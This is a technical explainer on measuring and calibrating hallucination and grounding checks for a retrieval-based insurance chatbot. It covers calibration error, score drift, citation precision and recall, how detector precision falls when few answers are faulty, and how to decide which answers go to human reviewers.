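Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six English-language question sets and prompted them to give the probability that each answer was correct. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

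The size of the error depended on difficulty. In one set of questions, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and a minimum age, then gave the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true chance came from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The models lowered their confidence on hard questions, but by too little. If the same pattern held for the insurer's assistant, it would be most overconfident on difficult coverage questions, where a warning would be most useful.

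ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which needs no grouping. A model that guessed among four options and always stated 25% would have an expected score of 0.1875, and lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Flash-Lite was one of the newer models in the test, so an upgrade does not guarantee better calibration.

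*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to the insurer's. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its mean stated probability was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure ranking precisely, but the result suggests that even a very capable model can have some idea of which problems are easier for it while greatly overestimating its chances overall.

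### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration converts a score into a better probability without retraining the check. The most common method, temperature scaling, first turns a score *p* into log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then divides by a number T called the temperature:

recalibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature (T) above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.81. An analyst chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. Na used a single temperature to reduce ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard that returns a verdict without written reasoning.

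However, temperature scaling can't repair the insurer's score, because it never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, and a score of 0.85 needs to become about 0.18. The scores may be too high because the supplier fitted the check on a test set in which half the examples were faulty. OpenAI's benchmark for its own check has this balance, with 150 contradicted or unsupported statements and 150 others. Only 5% of the insurer's answers are faulty, so a score fitted to a balanced set would greatly overstate the risk.

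If that is the only cause, the insurer can correct for it by multiplying the odds of each score by the odds at 5% prevalence divided by the odds at 50%, which is (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.50 / 0.50), or about 0.053. Mean scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.85 then become about 0.6%, 5% and 23%. The observed frequencies were 1.0%, 2.2% and 18.2%, so the ECE falls from about 0.29 to about 0.02. Methods that fit a more flexible curve can correct other distortions, but they need more labelled faults, and the insurer has only ten outside its top group.

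The insurer should test any correction on a fresh labelled sample, because a curve nearly always fits the examples used to draw it. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on the XSTest dataset and then applied them elsewhere. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 28.6% to 26.0% on another set of prompts. MD-Judge's average error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels and adjusts for the score a guard gives to an empty input. It reduced Llama-Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8%, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

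None of these corrections improves the ranking. The insurer's top group still contains the same 40 faults and leaves out the same ten. A correction also can't separate answers that had identical scores. If the insurer recalibrates, it has to change its threshold too. If it left the threshold at 0.80, only answers with an original score of about 0.99 would reach it, and the guardrail would flag almost nothing.

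### Reading a month of scores

Even without labels, the insurer can learn a good deal from a histogram of the month's scores with narrow bins. A spike at one exact value is worth checking. A spike at 0.0 may consist of errors that the software logged as scores, and spikes at round numbers suggest that a model is stating its confidence in words. In the age-at-death test, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the stated confidence figures from non-reasoning models and 61.1% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities.

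Spikes in the scores mean that moving the threshold can affect many answers at once or none. If many answers score exactly 0.80, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 releases all of them, while raising it from 0.81 to 0.84 may change nothing. In an extreme case, Na found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons in writing were at zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values changes almost nothing. When Na allowed this guard to flag only 1% of harmless text, its recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

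When many answers score near the threshold, a small change in the scores will change many decisions. The insurer's flagged answers all score at least 0.80 and average 0.85, so at least half of them must score below 0.90. If an update to the check lowered every score by 0.10, the guardrail would stop flagging at least half of these answers. The insurer can use its saved scores to count the answers within 0.02 or 0.05 of the threshold.

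It should also draw the histogram separately for each language and topic. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work that found poorer calibration in low-resource languages and in those very different from English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models on equivalent questions in English and 13 other languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in the other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Fitting a separate temperature for each language reduced the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident.

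A threshold tuned on one kind of input may also fail on another. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that an uncalibrated guard's confidence was not stable when the task format changed, for example when the guard had to judge an AI agent's actions. A threshold the insurer chose on short chat answers may therefore not suit long letters, and a single histogram combining scores from both could hide the difference.

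### When the distribution moves

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of how far a distribution has moved between two periods. For each group of scores, it takes the change in the group's share and multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The insurer compares this month with last month:

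| Score | Last month | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| 0.30 to below 0.80 | 8% | 18% | 0.081 |
| 0.80 and above | 22% | 22% | 0 |

The index is about 0.097. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, so an alarm set at that level would not go off, even though the middle group has more than doubled. With nearly 100,000 scores in each month, chance alone would produce an index far below 0.001. The flag rate did not change, so the index would have been exactly zero if the insurer had used only two groups, flagged and passed.

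The index does not show what caused a change. Customers may have asked different questions, such as more about frozen pipes during a cold spell. The assistant's model may have changed and begun to write longer answers. The check's model may have changed, as it did at MagicSchool, or somebody may have altered the check's configuration. Several of these can happen in the same week.

Changing the assistant's model can also affect the guard's calibration, even if the guard stays the same. Liu and colleagues used Llama-Guard to classify responses to jailbreak prompts from ten different models. Its ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. If the insurer recalibrates the guard and then switches models, the recalibration may no longer hold.

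Bedrock's grounding filter has two tiers, and AWS warns that they can give the same answer different scores, so a change of tier can easily be mistaken for a change in the answers. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversation, and its scores vary less when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning. An answer that opens with "Good news, you should be fine" might therefore pass on Standard and fail on Classic, with the same threshold and policy document.

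An engineer can change the tier by accident. Updating a Bedrock guardrail replaces the whole policy configuration, and if the update request omits the tier, Bedrock resets it to Classic. If an engineer raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.72 and forgets to include the tier, the number of blocked answers may rise sharply, and the team would probably blame the new threshold or the assistant. Classic also supports only English, French and Spanish, so the guardrail would no longer support customers who write in other languages. The insurer should record the tier with each score, and AWS advises testing thresholds on the company's own data before changing the tier.

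The insurer can narrow down the cause of a shift in scores by keeping a few hundred old answers, with the documents originally supplied to the check, and rescoring them with the current check each week. If their scores change by more than they normally vary between runs, the check or its configuration has changed. Otherwise, the new answers differ from the old ones. The insurer can then ask the assistant a fixed set of questions, with the same policy documents, to help separate a change in the assistant's model from a change in what customers ask.

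Even a perfectly stable distribution is not evidence of accuracy. If a software bug randomly shuffled the scores among the answers, the histogram, flag rate and PSI would not change. But the guardrail would be flagging answers at random, and would catch about 22% of the faults instead of 80%.

A shift in the distribution of scores is not evidence of harm either. The share of answers in the insurer's middle group grew by ten percentage points. If all of that growth came from unsupported claims replacing sound answers, the share of faulty answers would have roughly tripled. If it all came from more cautious wording of sound answers, customers would have lost nothing. The histogram is the same in both cases. In the labelled sample, which has the same share of answers in each group as this month's scores, 176 of the 180 answers in the middle group were sound.

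## Checking citations and factual claims

The software gave the burst-pipe answer a score of 0.91 by comparing it with the policy documents. The score doesn't show how the software made the comparison, so the insurer should also record which claims it found, which documents it opened, which passage it read and what it concluded about each claim. An error at any of these steps can look like a success in the records.

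### One answer with two citations

Suppose the assistant wrote this to the customer:

> Your policy covers water damage from a burst pipe, up to £10,000 [home policy, section 4]. The cover continues while the house is empty for two months [home policy, section 9]. We will also pay for a hotel during the repairs.

Section 4 does cover burst pipes up to £10,000. But section 9 ends that cover once nobody has lived in the house for 30 days in a row, and neither section mentions hotels.

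The software first splits the answer into claims, each a single statement that can be true or false. This answer makes four: the policy covers burst pipes, the limit is £10,000, the cover continues in a house left empty for two months, and the insurer will pay for a hotel. If the software shortens the third claim to "the cover continues", section 4 seems to support it, and the sentence passes without a check on whether the cover continues in an empty house. Software that checks only sentences with citations would skip the hotel claim, which has none. OpenAI's tutorial *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* recommends judging the answer as a whole as well as sentence by sentence, so that the check doesn't lose context.

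The software then confirms that each cited source exists. It should look up the source's identifier in the insurer's own list of documents, because a language model can wrongly confirm that a source exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real and received the answer that it was. A search of a legal database would have exposed the fake decisions, but it wouldn't show whether a real decision supports the claim it is cited for.

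Both of the assistant's citations pass this test, although section 9 contradicts the sentence that cites it. *MuninAI* (2026) reports the same gap for a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers. A test for made-up citations found no invented identifiers for papers in the local library with any of three models. But a judging model found support for only 63% and 54% of the claims from the two Qwen models. The judge may have missed support for some of the other claims, because it compared each claim with one passage at a time and some claims may need two.

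Next, the software has to find the right passage. Suppose section 9 opens by promising to cover the home while the customer is away, and gives the 30-day limit two paragraphs later. A search for text that resembles the claim would probably return the opening, so the check would find support in the cited section and miss the limit. Splitting documents into short passages makes this more likely, because it can separate a rule from its exception. A large collection of documents also makes the search harder. When OpenAI enlarged the document store for its hallucination check from 1 to 105 megabytes, the default model's precision at 80% recall fell from 0.851 to 0.722. OpenAI attributes such declines to the growing number of irrelevant documents.

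After finding a passage, the software checks whether it supports the claim. The usual test is entailment, which means that the claim must be true if the passage is, so sharing words with the passage is not enough. In an example from AWS, 23.99% is the charge for paying a credit card bill late in a bank's documents, but the card's transaction charge in the answer. AWS classes the answer as ungrounded, although the figure and the words "credit card" both appear in the source.

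An unsupported claim can also pass a check because nothing contradicts it. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, found that a plausible invented claim received a normal entailment score as long as it didn't conflict with the trial record. The promise of a hotel is such a claim. *Faithful by Design* concludes that these scores can't fully replace human review for finding unsupported claims.

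Finally, the software combines the verdicts:

| Claim | Section cited | What the sections state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers burst pipes | 4 | The same | Supported |
| The limit is £10,000 | 4 | The same | Supported |
| The cover continues for two months in an empty house | 9 | The cover ends after 30 days | Contradicted |
| The insurer will pay for a hotel | None | Nothing | Uncheckable |

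An answer can get a high average score and still contain a false statement. *GSAR* (2026) describes how RAGAS, a tool for evaluating answers, splits an answer into statements and computes the share that the retrieved text supports. For the burst-pipe answer, that share is 0.5. Six more supported statements would raise it to 0.8, and the answer would pass a check that required 0.7 while still containing the false promise.

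A stricter rule flags the whole answer if any claim fails. Bedrock does the opposite when it measures relevance (whether the answer addresses the question). It processes a response in chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any chunk is. AWS also warns that when an application streams an answer as the model writes it, the filter may mark the answer as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

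### What to log

The simplest measure is the share of citations that resolve, meaning they lead to an existing document and section. Both citations in the burst-pipe answer resolve, so its share is 100%.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines citation recall and citation precision in the form most relevant here. Its benchmark, ALCE, treats each sentence of an answer as a statement. A statement has a citation recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise its recall is 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements. In the burst-pipe answer, only the first of three sentences is supported by its citation, so citation recall is 1/3.

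Citation precision is an average over citations. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- the cited passage does not entail the statement by itself; and
- the statement's other citations still entail it when this one is removed.

The citation of section 4 scores 1 and the citation of section 9 scores 0, because the sentence citing section 9 has no support, so citation precision is 1/2. If the first sentence had also cited a section on legal expenses, that citation would be irrelevant and precision would fall to 1/3. The rule can be harsh on partial support. If one passage supports half of a sentence and another supports all of it, the citation of the first counts as irrelevant.

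Citation precision and recall describe the citations the assistant wrote. They are easy to confuse with the guardrail's own precision and recall, which describe the answers it flagged.

An answer can also score highly on citations without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get an almost perfect citation score by copying the top search result and citing it. The insurer's assistant could do the same by quoting section 4 in reply to every question about pipes.

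A correct citation does not prove that the model used the source, either. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model may answer from memory and then add a citation that happens to be right. This does the customer no harm at the time, but the model would probably give the same answer after the insurer changed the policy, so past citation scores would be a poor guide to how it performs on new wording. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version. ChatGPT answered factual questions without any documents, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. The answers were almost as correct as those written from documents (38.3 against 40.4 out of 100), but citation recall was 26.7 instead of 73.6.

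The remaining measures count claims. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), which checks biomedical answers, computes the share of claims that the evidence entails separately from the share it contradicts. The two need not add up to 100%, and the rest are the claims that the evidence doesn't settle. For the burst-pipe answer, the log would contain:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that resolve | 2 / 2 | 100% |
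| Citation recall | 1 / 3 sentences | 33% |
| Citation precision | 1 / 2 citations | 50% |
| Claims supported | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| Claims contradicted | 1 / 4 | 25% |
| Claims uncheckable | 1 / 4 | 25% |

A dashboard that showed only the first row would report a perfect result.

### Why "uncheckable" needs its own count

A claim is uncheckable if the text supplied to the check neither supports nor contradicts it. If the insurer counts uncheckable claims as supported, its error figures omit the hotel promise. If it counts them as contradicted, the assistant appears to misstate the policy when a document is merely missing.

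*MuninAI* reports how an incomplete log hid a large difference between two versions of an assistant. The system retrieved passages at several stages, but an early version of the log left some of them out, so the judge could find no support for claims based on those passages. The comparison showed no difference, on two models and in three separate runs. When the team reran the same questions with a complete log, the share of supported claims was 29% for ordinary retrieval and 63% for the fuller system on one model, and 28% and 54% on the other. A count of uncheckable claims would have given the team an earlier reason to look at the log.

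Claims that cannot be checked against a supplied text can still be true. In the same study, a version with no retrieval, and so no supplied text, answered between 34% and 41% of questions correctly. For an insurer, though, a promise with no basis in the policy is a fault even if it turns out to be right, so an uncheckable claim about cover should still count against the answer.

The insurer should record why a claim could not be checked. If the complete policy doesn't mention hotels, the assistant has gone beyond its sources. If the policy has a section on hotels but the search missed it, the search needs fixing. If the text was too long for the check, somebody has to split it.

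Some software returns a score even when it couldn't judge the answer. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a check in the company's guardrail library that uses a language model to judge answers. If the model reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, the check returns 0.0 and blocks the answer. Because 0.0 also means inaccurate, the log looks the same as it would for a false claim. OpenAI's check returns 0.0 for malformed output, but that score lets the answer pass.

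### A supported claim can still be false

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) separates grounding from factuality, or whether a statement is true in the world. Suppose the pre-March 2026 edition of the policy allowed a house to be empty for 90 days. If the software supplied that edition, the answer about two months would be fully grounded and every citation would resolve, but the customer would still be uninsured.

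Language models don't reliably flag bad sources. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence, some of it dangerous, and found that they reasoned from it with high confidence. Out-of-date reference data can also go unnoticed. The clinical study *Faithful by Design* used a medical knowledge base that stopped in December 2020, and 43% of the trial abstracts fell outside its coverage. The system kept processing recent trials without help from the knowledge base.

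An answer can be wrong even when the document behind it is sound. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and supplies them to the model, as the insurer's does. About 2% of answers came with sources but were still wrong. A measure that only checks whether an answer has sources would count all of these as successes.

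The insurer needs a separate check on the documents. It can record each policy's effective dates and compare them with the customer's contract, which may be an older edition than the one on sale. It can also check a few answers against what the customer is actually entitled to, instead of against the retrieved text. If many answers match the retrieved text but not the entitlement, the problem is in the document store, and a better grounding check won't fix it.

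### Comparing the methods

An entailment model is a fairly small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Related detectors are trained on answers in which people have marked the unsupported words. Both are fast, but their accuracy depends on how closely their training data resemble the answers they check.

An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions. In NVIDIA's version, the model answers yes or no to whether the evidence entails the answer, and NVIDIA warns that the result depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt. By default, a developer has to switch the check on before each message that needs it, and the example code switches it off afterwards. If the insurer's developers enabled it only for questions they recognised as about cover, a question about cover phrased in an unexpected way would go unchecked.

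Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, used the same prompt to ask four open models whether an answer contained anything unsupported. The models' AUROC, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. The prompt was untuned, so better instructions would probably raise these figures. The paper also proposes a probe, a simple classifier that reads an open model's internal state as it processes the answer. With the same four models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894.

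OpenAI's check searches a document store for evidence instead of relying on the passages that the assistant received, so it could find section 9 even if the assistant had seen only section 4. A check that uses the assistant's passages repeats any mistake in the original search. The extra search takes time and can return irrelevant text.

If an application supplies several sources, Bedrock's grounding check combines them before computing a score. An answer that cites section 9 for something found only in section 4 can therefore pass. The insurer needs a separate check to confirm that each cited section supports the claim it is cited for.

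NVIDIA's library can also check an answer without documents. By default, it generates two extra answers and asks a model whether the original agrees with them. Like other measures of agreement, this misses errors that appear in every answer.

Automated reasoning takes the most work to set up. People or software translate the policy into logical rules, such as "if the house has been empty for more than 30 days, there is no cover for burst pipes". Another step translates the answer into the same form, and a solver checks whether the two are consistent. The solver's logic is exact, but the translation can introduce errors. If someone leaves out an exception, the solver will reach the wrong conclusion even though it applies the rules correctly. Open-ended wording such as "reasonable care" is also hard to write as a rule.

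The table compares the methods for which delays or limits are available. Rathmayr and colleagues measured the first four delays, but not all on the same machine, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | What it needs | Limit on length | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (MiniCheck) | Source and answer | Set by the model | 131 ms |
| Trained detector (LettuceDetect-large) | Source, question and answer | Set by the model | 81 ms |
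| Probe | Source, question, answer and an open model | 4,096 tokens in all | 60 to 198 ms |
| Small LLM judge (Qwen2.5 3B) | Source, question, answer and instructions | Set by the model | 41 ms |
| OpenAI's search-based check | A document store | Tested with stores of up to 105 MB | About 7 s (median) |
| Bedrock's grounding check | Source, question and answer | 100,000, 1,000 and 5,000 characters respectively | Not given in AWS's guide |

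The probe's software keeps only the first 4,096 tokens of its input. The answer comes last, so a long policy could push part of it past the limit, and the check would still return a score. Every input in the tests fitted within the limit. An insurer using such a tool should record the input's length and treat any shortened input as uncheckable.

### How accurate the checks are

OpenAI tested its check on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, using 15 company filings as the source. Half of the statements were faulty. With the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, precision was 0.806 at a recall of 0.80. The larger GPT-5 had a lower precision of 0.732 at the same recall.

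The test's design makes these figures hard to apply elsewhere. The filings clearly contradicted the faulty statements or did not support them at all, so the test left out subtler errors, such as a rule stated without its exception. The test also used prepared statements, while the insurer's assistant writes whole answers that may mix a false claim with several true ones.

OpenAI's tutorial reports a higher precision (0.97) and recall (1.00) for a judge based on GPT-4o. But the code measures how well the judge identifies accurate answers, so neither figure gives the share of errors it caught. The recall means the judge passed every accurate sentence, and the precision means 97% of the sentences it passed came from accurate answers. A program that passed everything would get the same scores if 97% of all the sentences came from accurate answers. GPT-4o also wrote the policies, conversations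 and labels, so the test contains no independent judgment of what is accurate.

Testing a detector on artificial errors can make it look much better than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on errors that a model was instructed to make and on natural errors, which models made without being told to. A language model fine-tuned as a detector had an F1 of 0.996 on the instructed errors, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two of the three sets of natural errors. No detector reached 0.7 on any of those three sets.

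Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TRIVIA+, also includes long source texts, some of more than 90,000 characters. Every detector did worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters. The F1 of a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 0.712 on the shortest sources to 0.621 on the longest, and the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Another method could not process 14% to 22% of the responses because the sources were too long. An insurance policy can easily exceed 5,000 characters, so the insurer should test a checker on complete policies as well as short extracts.

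The people who label a test also make mistakes. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each item. Labeling with a language model is cheaper but can badly distort the scores. One judge had an F1 of 0.929 against labels from a language model and 0.692 against the human labels. A vendor that reports a score above 0.9 should explain who or what produced the labels.

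A checker's accuracy also varies with the subject. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports results for MiniCheck-7B on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets in which the checker decides whether documents support a claim. MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, ranged from 59.2% on one dataset to 88.0% on another, with an average of 77.4%. Guessing would give 50%.

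These tests mostly use older models, and none uses insurance policies, so they give the insurer only an initial expectation that a checker will catch many errors and raise many false alarms.

### Precision when few answers are faulty

In most of these tests, between a third and a half of the items are faulty, but the share is usually much lower in actual use. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for a selection of models, estimated by a judging model, that range from about 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for Qwen2.5-72B. At the insurer, 5% of answers are faulty.

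As prevalence falls, so does precision, even if the check's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. OpenAI doesn't publish the false-alarm rate for its test, though the other figures imply it. At a recall of 0.80, the check flagged 120 of the 150 faulty statements. If those were 80.6% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 149 statements in all, of which about 29 were sound:

false-alarm rate = 28.9 / 150 = 0.193

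The insurer has 97,000 answers with a completed check. At 5% prevalence, 4,850 are faulty and 92,150 are sound. If the rates from OpenAI's test held for whole answers, the month would look like this:

| | Faulty answers (4,850) | Sound answers (92,150) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,880 | 17,744 | 21,624 |
| Passed | 970 | 74,406 | 75,376 |

precision = 3,880 / 21,624 = 18%

So precision falls from 81% to 18%, even though the check and its threshold stay the same. The check would flag 21,624 answers, more than a fifth of the total, and someone would have to decide what to do with them. It would also pass 970 faulty answers, which anyone reviewing only the flagged ones would not see. Recalibrating the scores would not improve these figures.

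The same calculation works for other published results. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives complete counts for a detector tested on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a public set of answers with human labels. The detector flagged 740 faulty answers and missed 203. It also flagged 176 of the 1,757 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The rates below for TRIVIA+ and the set of prompted errors follow from the precision, recall and prevalence that Chen and colleagues report.

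| Test | Share faulty in the test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's check, 300 statements | 50% | 80% | 19% | 81% | 18% |
| Detector on RAGTruth | 35% | 78% | 10% | 81% | 29% |
| LLM judge on TRIVIA+ | 35% | 82% | 29% | 60% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned detector on prompted errors | 50% | 99% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 98% |

The OpenAI check and the RAGTruth detector have the same precision in their own tests, but at 5% prevalence the detector is clearly better because its false-alarm rate is lower. Its figure may somewhat overstate its performance, since it comes from the best of five training runs. Precision stays high at 5% prevalence only in the last row, where the test used errors that a model was told to make. A buyer who saw only that test would expect almost no false alarms.

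Rathmayr and colleagues observed a similar effect. Their best probe had an F1 of 0.763 across all of RAGTruth's test answers, 35% of which were faulty. Its F1 fell to about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which were faulty. The lower prevalence of faulty answers may not explain the whole drop, because those models may also make errors that are harder to detect. The AUROC, which is insensitive to prevalence, fell much less, from 0.894 to about 0.82. An insurer that compared products on AUROC alone would learn little about how many false alarms to expect.

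Checking claims one at a time can make false alarms more common. Suppose each sound claim has a 19.3% chance of a false alarm, and the insurer flags an answer if any of its claims fails. If errors are independent, an answer with four sound claims has a 0.807⁴, or about 42%, chance of passing, so the guardrail would flag about 58% of such answers. Errors within one answer are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but longer answers would still be flagged wrongly more often.

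At 5% prevalence and 80% recall, the check would need a false-alarm rate of about 4.2% to reach 50% precision. The insurer could raise the threshold, but the check would then miss more faulty answers. It could also run a second check on the flagged answers and keep only the flags that the second check confirms. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 3,104 faulty answers and about 3,417 sound ones would still be flagged. Precision would rise to about 48%, but overall recall would fall from 80% to 64%.

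Two language models with similar instructions may well misread the same sentence, which would reduce the gain from using both. Combining different kinds of check probably works better. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the scores of their best probe with those of LettuceDetect-large, the F1 on answers from the two GPT models rose from about 0.40 to between 0.56 and 0.58.

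## Deciding which answers go to a human reviewer

At the error rates in OpenAI's test, the insurer's check flags 21,624 answers a month, and about 18% of them are faulty. The insurer has promised that a person will review every doubtful answer, but it employs only four reviewers. It has to decide which answers count as doubtful and what to do with those that nobody reads in time.

### Review triggers

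A review trigger is a rule that sends an answer to a person. The common ones find different faults:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score past a threshold | Answers that the check rates as risky | Faulty answers with low scores |
| Middle band of scores | Answers on which the check is undecided | Faults with scores at either extreme |
| Failed citation | Missing sources and contradicted claims | Uncited claims, and claims that match an outdated policy |
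| Disagreement between checks | Mistakes that only one check makes | Mistakes that both checks make |
| High-stakes topic | Faults on that topic, however confident the model is | Faults on other topics, and questions the software misclassifies |
| Customer's complaint | Faults that the customer notices | Faults that stay hidden until she makes a claim |
| Random draw | Every kind of fault, in proportion | Most faults, because the draw is usually small |

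A complaint also comes too late to stop the answer.

Companies can combine several conditions for sending an answer to a human reviewer. AWS's *JSON Schema for Human Loop Activation Conditions in Amazon Augmented AI* describes how developers can join conditions with "and" or "or" in a review service that is now closed to new customers. For example, a scanned form can go to a person if the software has low confidence in an important field or cannot find it. Developers can also send a fixed percentage of forms regardless of confidence scores, which AWS suggests as a way to audit the model.

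If any single trigger can send an answer to review, the queue grows quickly as triggers are added. Bhavsar calculates in *Implementing AI Guardrails* that five checks in a row, each 90% accurate, would block 41% of legitimate traffic. One answer can also set off several triggers, and the insurer should record all of them so that it can tell which trigger it could remove without catching fewer faults.

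Sending only a middle band of scores to reviewers, such as Bhavsar's 0.15 to 0.85, works only if the scores outside the band are reliable. The insurer's highest-scoring group averages 0.85, yet 82% of its answers are sound, so automatically blocking answers that score above 0.85 would probably withhold mostly sound ones.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires companies that build on its models to have some answers reviewed because of their topic. A qualified person with the authority to change advice or a decision in a high-risk area must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual. For insurance, this includes deciding claims and determining coverage. General information that doesn't apply to anyone's particular circumstances is exempt, so explaining section 9 would probably need no review, while telling a customer that her own empty house is covered might. Many questions to an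 insurer's assistant are about cover, so this rule could send even more answers to reviewers than the score does.

The policy also exempts some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying a claim. The insurer shouldn't extend that exemption to its chat answers. The insurer bears the loss if it pays a claim by mistake, but a customer may not buy the cover she needs if the assistant wrongly tells her she already has it.

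Some triggers for human review rely on signs of model uncertainty, such as a low token probability, a low stated confidence or disagreement among repeated answers. They cannot catch errors the model makes with high confidence. In *Confidently Wrong*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) tested three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on questions about company filings that required a calculation, and sampled eight more answers to each question. Depending on the model, 5% to 19% of all answers were wrong even though all eight repeats agreed with them.

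The study then simulated reviewers who could read 20% of the answers, starting with the most doubtful. When the ranking used the model's verdict on its own answer, alone or combined with token probabilities, reviewers saw only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 20% of them, so for one model the ranking was much worse than random selection. Probes of the model's internal state raised the figure to between 26% and 40%, but they need an open model and lost much of their accuracy on a different set of questions. The study didn't test a grounding check, which compares the answer with the policy and so doesn't depend on the model's doubt.

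### The error rate among released answers

Selective prediction is the study of systems that handle some cases themselves and pass on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide. The field's main tool is the risk–coverage curve. To draw one, an analyst ranks the answers from safest to riskiest, releases the safest share, and plots the error rate among released answers against the share released. "Coverage" here means the share released without review, not the share with a completed check.

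The insurer can draw a rough curve from its labelled sample of 1,000 answers:

| Answers released without review | Share released | Faulty among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.30 | 60% | 6 of 600 | 1.0% |
| Scores below 0.80 | 78% | 10 of 780 | 1.3% |
| All | 100% | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |

Checking the top group would take 220 reviews and find at most 40 faults, or one for every five or six reviews. Adding the middle group would take another 180 reviews and find at most four more, or one for every 45.

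*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives a fuller curve of error rate against confidence, based on 1,218 test prompts. The model's error rate was 7.3% across all its answers and 2.6% across the most confident 80%. The most confident 35% contained no errors. The least confident fifth therefore contained 64 of the 89 errors.

The same study used a larger model in place of a human reviewer. Sending it the least confident 10% of answers raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, but sending it half lowered accuracy to 87.7%, because the larger model was less accurate overall than the system. Sending more answers for review helps only while the reviewer is more accurate than the system on those answers.

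Tightening the threshold can raise the error rate among released items, depending on how the score relates to the errors (*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, 2026). A company therefore has to measure the error rate at different thresholds on labelled answers.

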